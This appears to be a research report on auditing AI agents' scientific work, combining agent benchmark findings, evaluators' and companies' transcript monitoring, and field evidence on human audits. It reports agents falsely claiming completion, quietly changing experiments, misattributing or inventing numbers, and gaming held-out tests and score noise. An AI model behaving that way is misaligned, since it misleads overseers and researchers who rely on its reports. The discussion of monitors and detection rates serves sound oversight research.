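Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, had agents reproduce published experiments in 30 runs covering 12 areas of machine learning. Their framework turned each paper into a contract listing the components, data, baselines and measures that the run had to include. After each run, automated checks compared the results with the paper's, the code and logs with the contract, and the program's structure with the original method's. A run counted as clean only if it passed all the checks and took no shortcuts. Seventeen of the 30 runs (57%) were not clean.

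In 16 of the 17 flawed runs, the agent stopped early while claiming to have finished, so the 57% flaw rate mostly reflects unfinished work. In six runs the agent changed the experiment without saying so, and in five it replaced the method with something trivial. Depending on how these two categories overlap, they cover between six and 11 runs (20% to 37%). Four runs were so small that they reversed the paper's conclusion, and two saved correct numbers under the wrong names, which is only a formatting fault. Yu and colleagues designed the checks themselves and don't report how often the checks were wrong.

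Agents did worse on *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark that asks them to write whole papers. Nine agents each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and an AI judge checked the 135 papers for integrity. It passed 21 and failed 84%. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge, built on another company's model, graded 30 of the papers with the same instructions and passed twice as many of them as the first judge had. If that ratio held for all 135 papers, 42 would pass and 69% would fail.

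Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite two more counts. SciIntegrity-Bench deliberately puts agents in situations that tempt them to compromise their research, and 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed output. In the outside evaluation of The AI Scientist, five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers the system completed contained wrong or invented numbers.

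| Benchmark or system | What the researchers counted | Share flawed | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductions by Yu and colleagues | 30 runs | 57% | Any of five departures from the original experiment |
| *Into the Unknown* | 135 papers | 84% | Failing an AI judge's integrity check |
| SciIntegrity-Bench | 231 runs | 34% | A failed run or flawed output |
| The AI Scientist | 7 papers | 57% | Wrong or invented numbers |

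Pooling these rates would give a meaningless figure. The first three together come to 53%, but without SciIntegrity-Bench the figure is 79%, so the pooled rate depends mainly on which benchmark had the most runs. One study counts a run that stops early as a flaw, while in another such a run might never become a paper. SciIntegrity-Bench measures flaws under temptation, so its rate could be well above the rate in ordinary work. Many of the agents that Yu and colleagues studied ran out of memory or time, which a developer with more computing power could often prevent. None of the studies drew its tasks at random from the work that a developer's agents do.

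A developer therefore has to measure its own rate, and if flaws are nearly this common, the first month of audits will reveal it. If the true rate is 30%, 100 random audits with a catch rate of 0.6 and no false alarms would find about 18 flawed runs. Dividing by the catch rate gives an estimate of 30%, with a standard error of 6.4 points. After such a result, the developer would do better to repair the system before running another 1,000 tasks than to worry about the exact audit rate.

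### Errors, shortcuts and misreporting

The word "flaw" here covers at least three things. An agent makes an error when it tries to do the task properly but gets something wrong. It takes a shortcut when it does less than the task requires, and it misreports when its report doesn't match what it did. A run can have all three flaws or only one. For example, an agent that trains on a tenth of the data and says so has taken a shortcut but hasn't misreported anything.

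*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives examples from a computational biology lab that tests agents on its everyday tasks. One possible error comes from moving data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks the difference shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs and the plot looks right, but each label describes the wrong moment in a fly's movement.

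The lab also caught an agent taking a shortcut. The agent was supposed to compute the average speed of each fly in a group and then average those values, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

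The best evidence on misreporting comes from 256 numerical claims that people traced by hand in 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other fifth had no source. The AI judge's verdicts fit this pattern. The judge often failed papers because the text did not match the code or the recorded numbers, but almost never for overt cheating such as hard-coded results or leaked test data.

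A program that only checks whether each reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would therefore miss most misattributed numbers, accepting 87% to 95% of them. *Beyond fabrication* also introduces a stricter program that tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. It certified 23% of the claims, and people agreed with 78 of those 85 certifications. Most of the claims it didn't certify were also traceable, so an auditor can use it to skip some claims but shouldn't treat the rest as false.

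Very little is known about whether agents intend to mislead. Misattributed numbers could come from careless bookkeeping or from an agent picking whichever number looks best. Researchers could get some evidence by checking whether the wrong numbers make results look better more often than worse. But even such a bias might come from training that rewarded impressive papers, without any plan to mislead.

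The strongest hint that a flaw was deliberate comes from InnovationEval, the evaluation in which agents knowingly submitted the best of many near-identical training runs and barely disclosed it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator, Owen, removed the selection that went beyond the task, so the practice changed the conclusion whatever the agents intended.

Other cases look more like habit than calculation. One user told Claude that its real goal was a good score on a hidden test set. Claude still used its last 13 submissions to rerun the same algorithm with different random seeds, trying to get a lucky score on a separate validation set. This shortcut did nothing for the test score, so it doesn't fit the theory of deterrence, which assumes that an agent cheats when it benefits from cheating.

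Many of the shortcuts in the study by Yu and colleagues came after the agent ran into an obstacle. In one run, part of the system wouldn't compile, so the agent looked up the answers by matching text and got similar scores without training anything. In another, a download failed, and the agent trained a model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained one, which made the comparison with the original paper worthless. Giving agents enough computing time and some credit for honestly reporting failure might therefore prevent many such shortcuts.

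### How evaluators and developers check runs now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, looks for cheating by reviewing the transcripts of its tests. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (CAISI, 2025) warns that reading every transcript by hand takes too long, while spot checks may miss behaviour as rare as cheating. The earlier calculations for rare flaws support the point about spot checks.

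CAISI therefore has several AI models read the transcripts and combines their scores, and people review what the models flag. Its staff first made the models deliberately oversensitive, for example by having them flag every internet search, and then refined the rules by hand. The models became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. Open-ended research rarely has an intended solution, so a developer checking it would usually have to work without one.

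Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. In one security test, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a software weakness, although it considered downloading the source code reasonable. A flag raised under a rule like that may reflect only a badly written rule. Research instructions are often even vaguer, and it may be impossible to tell whether an agent that dropped an experiment broke a rule or used its judgement.

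AI companies have a similar arrangement for agents they use internally. AI monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers examine the ones the monitors flag. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses what companies disclose about this monitoring. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about it.

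Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

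GovAI asks companies to publish the share of agents' output that they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Multiplying the first three figures gives the probability of detecting an attack. If a company monitored 90% of output, its system sent 70% of attacks to reviewers, and the reviewers escalated 60% of those, it would detect about 38% of attacks. An outsider who knew only the monitor's flag rate couldn't calculate this probability. The estimate would hold only for attacks that resemble the synthetic ones.

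These figures concern sabotage and other harmful actions. Even less information is public about the quality of agents' research. No developer appears to publish an audit probability, audit depth or catch rate for its agents' research runs.

One problem is that the runs are hard to study. One team doing automated alignment research gives each task to four to six Claude agents, which produce a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. The researcher in charge of one run thought it had gone well, but a closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, another had started optimising against the held-out test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the scores. Some agents in another run, which the researcher had written off, had done stretches of real work.

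The team suspects that researchers who already have an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect. This is another reason to choose at random what to read, since a random choice doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. The team's best method is to copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is working on. The answers were often frank, but an agent can lie.

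Passi and Singh are sceptical of asking agents to explain themselves, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. Reading the full record is also difficult. They cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read, and a research run can produce a far longer one. The information an auditor needs is also scattered across plans, tool calls and intermediate files.

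### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Many of the manuscripts were longer than 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that checking a piece of agent research takes three working days. At that rate, experts would need 17,328 hours to check all 722 manuscripts, which would take more than seven years at 200 hours a month.

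OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, mostly to repair proofs and correct or clarify claims. It found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026).

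The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, but this is only a minimum for the flaw rate, because other errors may have gone unnoticed. Two of the manuscripts relied on the first and shared its fault, so an expert who audited the first could have caught the fault in all three. An expert who audited a dependent manuscript and trusted the first would have missed it. OpenAI could therefore assign a higher audit probability to manuscripts that others rely on, as long as it recorded the probabilities and used them in any estimate.

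Nobody appears to have published an audit of a random sample of the manuscripts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant. He chose them by subject, and his count is better evidence of how interesting the manuscripts are than of whether they are correct. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Auditing a random sample could test this informed guess.

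Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This matters for the flaw rate because the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open, which may encourage false proofs. Suppose the model failed on 3,600 problems and 1% of those failures looked convincing enough to publish. Then 36 of the 372 published solutions, or about one in ten, would be wrong.

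### What a proof checker saves, and what it leaves to experts

Many of the manuscripts came with proof code in Lean, but sources differ on how many. Hindustan Times reported code for 127 of the 372 problems (34%) at release. The repository put the share at about 42% of the main results, and the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put it at about 45% of the papers in November. These counts use different units, and OpenAI said it would keep adding code. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code.

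Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes how a small program called the kernel checks proofs written in Lean. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 took about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could check. A day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof.

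At a rate of 45%, about 325 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have proof code. Checking those 325 by hand would take 7,800 hours. With the code, experts mainly have to compare each formal statement with its claim, which would take about 163 hours at half an hour per manuscript.

Even so, 163 hours is most of a 200-hour budget, and the remaining 37 are enough for only one full check. If the experts spent the whole budget on the manuscripts without code, they could do eight full checks, and each of those manuscripts would have a 2.1% chance of an audit, compared with 1.2% if the experts drew from all 722. A sensible compromise would be to check a random sample of the formal statements too. Forty statement checks would take 20 hours and leave enough time for seven full checks.

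Eight full checks are too few to show much about how common serious errors are. If one in ten of the 397 manuscripts had a serious error, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 42% of the time. A sample of 60 would estimate the rate with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, assuming the experts missed nothing, but would take 1,440 hours of expert time. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, and some of that money could pay for such a sample.

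Half an hour may also be far too little for the hardest statements. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Five physicists had to confirm that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. Fifteen days after the announcement, they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The Lean checker made it possible to accept the result without that understanding, but only after experts had examined what the code proved.

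A valid formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (about the equations of fluid flow) didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who built on an argument in the paper would still be relying on something no computer had checked.

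Experiments have no equivalent of Lean, but experts can design quick checks for particular kinds of work. In the biology lab that Passi and Singh studied, the lead researcher looks at a plot of a fly's left and right leg positions. A fly's legs alternate when it walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A developer could require agents to produce such plots with every run, which would save experts some set-up time in an audit. But the plot wouldn't reveal the error of one video frame, because the lines would still alternate.

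## Field evidence: what random audits do to people and institutions

Economists have tested how audits change the behaviour of village officials, taxpayers and factories, and have studied a lottery that sends auditors to Brazilian towns. The US government has audited clinical researchers since 1977.

### Announcing an audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether the threat of an audit reduces theft from village road projects. In 2003, 608 villages in Java were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The agency confirmed this by letter and visited one village in each of these subdistricts early to show that the threat was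 real.

Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and a survey team collected local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft. Comparing the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts gave the share of spending that was missing. The missing share was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. The 95% interval for this 8.5-point reduction runs from about zero to 17 points. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was 9.1 points and the evidence was slightly stronger.

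The threat of an audit seems to have produced the effect. Auditors visited most of the villages only after the engineers had finished measuring, and the results in these villages did not differ significantly from those in villages that auditors had also visited during construction.

Even so, about a fifth of the money was missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and could not support a prosecution. Officials had more reason to fear the village meeting where the auditors read out their findings. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6%. This suggests that the sanction mattered as well as the probability of an audit, although Olken did not vary publicity or punishment separately.

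For a developer choosing an audit rate, the trial's main limitation is that it compared only 4% with 100%. If the effect grew in proportion to the audit probability, going from 4% to 10% would have reduced missing spending by only about half a percentage point. Olken suspects that a rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit. At 100%, audits cost $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468.

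A Danish trial did vary the announced probability. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters raised the income people declared, and letters stating a higher audit probability raised it more. Because the letters arrived before any new audit, the announcement itself must have caused the increase.

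### Having been through an audit

Audited Danish taxpayers also declared substantially more self-reported income the next year, and Kleven and colleagues infer that they had raised their estimate of the chance of detection. An audit can change a taxpayer's view of the catch rate as well as of the audit probability. Someone who sees an inspector find a hidden payment may take the next audit more seriously without thinking it more likely.

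Brazil's anti-corruption programme offers a similar comparison on a larger scale. A lottery chooses municipalities, and federal auditors examine how they have spent federal money. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian institute IDP, counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because some municipalities were audited more than once, researchers could compare places that had already been audited with places facing their first audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely.

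If the lottery is fair, being drawn once does not make a municipality more likely to be drawn again, so something other than a higher audit probability must explain the 8%. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data and attribute most of the reduction to a greater perceived threat of sanctions outside elections, which would include prosecution. In Java, the reduction was largest where an election was near. The two results are compatible, since officials may fear whichever sanction they think likely. However, the Brazilian explanation depends on the model, because the lottery randomized audits but not sanctions.

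An 8% reduction is modest for an audit of a whole municipality. If one municipality in ten were audited and the audits had no effect on the others, corruption across all of them would fall by only 0.8%. To reduce it much more than that, an audit programme has to affect the municipalities it does not audit.

### When misconduct moves out of the auditor's sight

The Javanese auditors checked the accounts and the construction site, but not whom the project employed. Overall, 30% of households had paid work on the road. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of government officials became eight percentage points more likely to have such work, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Officials may have replaced theft with favours to their families. They may also have wanted workers they could trust, but then they would probably have hired more people with many social ties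 too, and Olken found no clear sign of that. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

In a separate part of the trial, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages fell, but missing materials did not, and the overall reduction in missing spending was too small to distinguish from chance. Workers had a personal reason to complain about unpaid wages, but no individual lost much when the road contained too little gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, the replies were more favourable, apparently because the heads gave the forms to supporters.

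In the Danish audits, tax evasion varied greatly with who reported the income. Kleven and colleagues found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, reports to the tax authority, and 37% for income that people report themselves. Because third parties report 95% of income, these rates imply that people evaded tax on only about 2% of all income. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), the researchers concluded that third-party reporting explains low evasion better than moral reluctance does. Character could still explain part of the difference between the two rates, because the two kinds of income often belong to different people.

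### When chosen inspections beat random ones

Factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat are the main field evidence against relying on random selection. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator on a trial that covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary. The trial doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. An earlier version of the paper reports that plants in this group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet their compliance rose only slightly.

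This is partly because the regulator reserved costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, which random visits seldom found. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra random visits as in the other group. A plant slightly over the limit could expect more visits and citations, but rarely a penalty large enough to make cleaning up worthwhile.

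When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Some plants received as many as ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Random inspections can still be useful. The same study found that the regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted, and an inspector who visits only suspected polluters learns little about the rest. But the result weakens the case for drawing every audit at random when the auditor knows who the worst offenders are and punishes only them. The comparison would change if plants could easily avoid whatever made the regulator suspicious.

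### Routine audits of clinical research

The closest human equivalent to auditing a research run is an inspection by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which compares the data in an application to sell a drug with the original records at a trial site. According to the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), an inspection of a domestic researcher took 70 hours on average, including preparation and the report, and cost $7,350. At that rate, the developer's 200 hours would cover fewer than three inspections.

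The FDA did about 350 of these inspections a year when it estimated that more than 30,000 researchers were running trials, or roughly one inspection for every 86 researchers. It favoured sites that contributed the most to a drug's apparent effect, often because they had enrolled the most patients. Of the 302 domestic inspections in 1997, 3.3% found major violations, 56.3% found lesser problems and 40.3% found none. The Institute of Medicine warns that these percentages can't be generalised to all researchers, because the sites were not a random sample.

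Audit results improved over the years. In *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices*, J. Leslie Glick, a management adviser who began proposing audits of research data in the 1970s, writes that serious deficiencies in clinical trials fell from 12% in 1977 to 6% in 1989. Glick credits the audits with this decline. A later study, described in FDAnews' *FDA GCP Inspections Increase; Violations Drop, Says 15-Year Study*, found that the share of routine data audits requiring no action rose from 16.9% in 1987–1991 to 55.8% in 2007–2011.

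These trends have no comparison group. Companies may have trained their researchers better for other reasons, and inspectors may have changed what they counted as a problem. FDAnews also reports that researchers generally did better on their second, third and fourth inspections. They may have learned from experience, but some of the worst researchers may also have stopped running trials, and a bad first result is likely to be followed by a better one just by chance.

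Over 15 years, citations for inadequate consent forms, poor tracking of trial drugs and failure to report side effects each fell from 13% to about 4%. Citations for departing from the trial's protocol stayed at 32%, and those for inadequate records stayed at 23%. Researchers may have fixed the problems that a form or checklist can fix but changed less about how they ran trials.

If the audits did deter misconduct, the more likely reason is that companies feared losing data they needed for approval. Punishment and publicity were too weak to explain much of the improvement. The Institute of Medicine says that formal disqualification took two to four years, during which a researcher could continue to run studies. Of six researchers in recent cases of serious misconduct, one had worked on 91 drug applications for 47 companies. None of the companies that used the six had reported them to the FDA.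 The companies left out the bad data but did not stop work at the sites. Violations also received little publicity. HealthDay's *Research Misconduct ID'd by FDA Often Unreported in Literature* (2015) describes a review of 57 trials in which the FDA had found its most serious class of violation. Only three of the 78 articles based on those trials mentioned the violations.

The programme has since struggled to maintain inspections that have no immediate deadline. Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024) reports that Congress's audit office found the FDA was increasingly forgoing random inspections and investigations of flagged problems. The FDA gave priority to pending applications from companies, whose fees fund much of its work. The number of inspectors for clinical research had fallen by 20% between 2018 and 2022. A developer whose experts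 do audits only when urgent work allows could expect the same result.

### What became of plans to audit published science

In the late 1980s, several people proposed extending random audits to published research. Stewart and Feder (1987) examined the papers that the cardiologist John Darsee, who had fabricated data, wrote with colleagues. They found many lapses by co-authors, referees and editors, and recommended studying randomly chosen papers to learn how common such lapses were. Drummond Rennie, an editor at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, did not think fraud was very common, but he believed the first step was to collect data, according to Mervis in *Random Audits Of Raw Data?*.

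Others saw audits as a threat to science. Congress had suggested an Office of Scientific Integrity that would audit laboratory records at random. Davis argued in *Fraud* that this was a bad idea because nobody had shown a substantial rise in fraud and politicians were confusing normal error with misconduct.

The government did create an office with that name, but it investigated allegations. Its parent department received 155 of them in fiscal years 1989 and 1990, and by April 1991 the office had closed about 110 cases, most without a finding of misconduct. Supervisors, collaborators or subordinates had often reported the known cases, at risk to their own careers. The National Academies' *Misconduct in Science* reviewed the evidence and concluded that the available data could not show how common misconduct was, a gap that a random sample would have addressed.

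In 1992, Glick argued for audits on financial grounds. He estimated that 10–20% of research and development involved questionable practices, and that audits would halve this share at a cost of 1% of research spending. Each dollar spent on audits would then keep $5 to $10 from funding questionable work. The United States was spending $150 billion on research, so audits would cost $1.5 billion and free a net $6 billion to $13.5 billion.

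The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed halving. If audits reduced questionable practices by 8%, the effect of a past audit in Brazil, each dollar spent on audits would save only $0.80 to $1.60. Glick also treats all money spent on questionable work as wasted, although a study with one misreported result may still contain useful findings.

Industry took up audits sooner than universities did. Nine of the 15 biotechnology companies that Glick contacted in 1993 had chosen to have their unregulated research audited, and eight of the nine audits had revealed questionable practices. Academic laboratories had no routine audits. In 2014, the funding agency Science Foundation Ireland decided to require routine data audits at the institutions it supported. Sarma's *Scientific Auditing Firms* (2016) was still proposing new organisations to audit the literature at random.

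A more recent estimate comes from a simulation in which laboratories that publish more papers spread their habits to others, so the quality of research declines. LSE's *Random audits could shift the incentive for researchers from quantity to quality* (2018) reports that auditing about 2% of published work stopped this decline, at a cost of about $16 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The simulated audits could identify and remove poor researchers, and they also led the colleagues of audited researchers to improve. Real audits would need to do both for 2% to be enough.

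### What could carry over to AI agents

The Danish gap between third-party and self-reported income is probably the most directly useful finding here. A developer's computing system can record every training run and every file an agent opens, without relying on the agent's report. If an agent trains 40 models and reports only the best, the system's log will list all 40. The agent would remain the main source on matters of judgement, such as why it considered a comparison fair. Checking the log would take less expert time, leaving more for these matters of judgement, and the Javanese trial suggests that misconduct might shift to them.

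The developer can also easily announce an audit rate by stating it in the agent's instructions, but the agent may not believe it. Javanese officials could hear about the early visits to neighbouring villages, and taxpayers remember their last audit. An agent that starts each run without memory of earlier ones has no such experience. The developer could give it a record of past audits, but the agent might be unable to verify the record and might take it for part of a test.

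Training can take the place of memory in a model, and one audit may then have a wider effect than it does with people. In Denmark, it was mainly the audited taxpayer who learned from an audit. If the developer trains a model on an audit's verdict, every later copy inherits the change, including copies whose runs nobody audited. Later copies also inherit the effects of a wrong verdict. People can also understand a severe penalty from a single warning, whereas rare and severe fines barely improved the model's answers in the training experiment by Wang and colleagues.

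Copies of one model also share a disposition, so their response to audits may be more abrupt than a human population's. Suppose 1,000 people would each stop cheating at a different detection probability, spread evenly between 0% and 20%. Raising detection from 5% to 6% would deter 50 of them. If 1,000 copies doing similar work all had a threshold of 5.5%, the same increase would deter all of them, while an increase from 3% to 5% would deter none. Real agents would fall in between, because tasks differ and a model does not always make the same choice. The 30% reduction in missing money in Java is therefore a poor forecast of how agents would respond to audits.

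Copies of a model share dispositions, so a developer couldn't single out suspect copies the way Gujarat's regulator could single out plants it expected to be dirty. The developer would have to target kinds of task, or projects where shortcuts bring more benefit. Reopening a model's other traces after one shortcut comes to light has a human parallel in the case of the researcher with 91 drug applications.

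Public exposure and lost elections have no obvious equivalent for an agent, but publishing audit results could put pressure on the company that runs it to repair its agents or audit more of their work. The drug companies that quietly dropped bad data show why outsiders might not want to leave this to the company. An outside body that wanted reliable figures would need to draw the sample of runs itself.

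Olken could observe each road under only one audit probability. A developer that tests whether audit warnings change its agents' behaviour could also give fresh copies of an agent the same task under announced audit rates of 4%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The Javanese trial did not test the intermediate rates.
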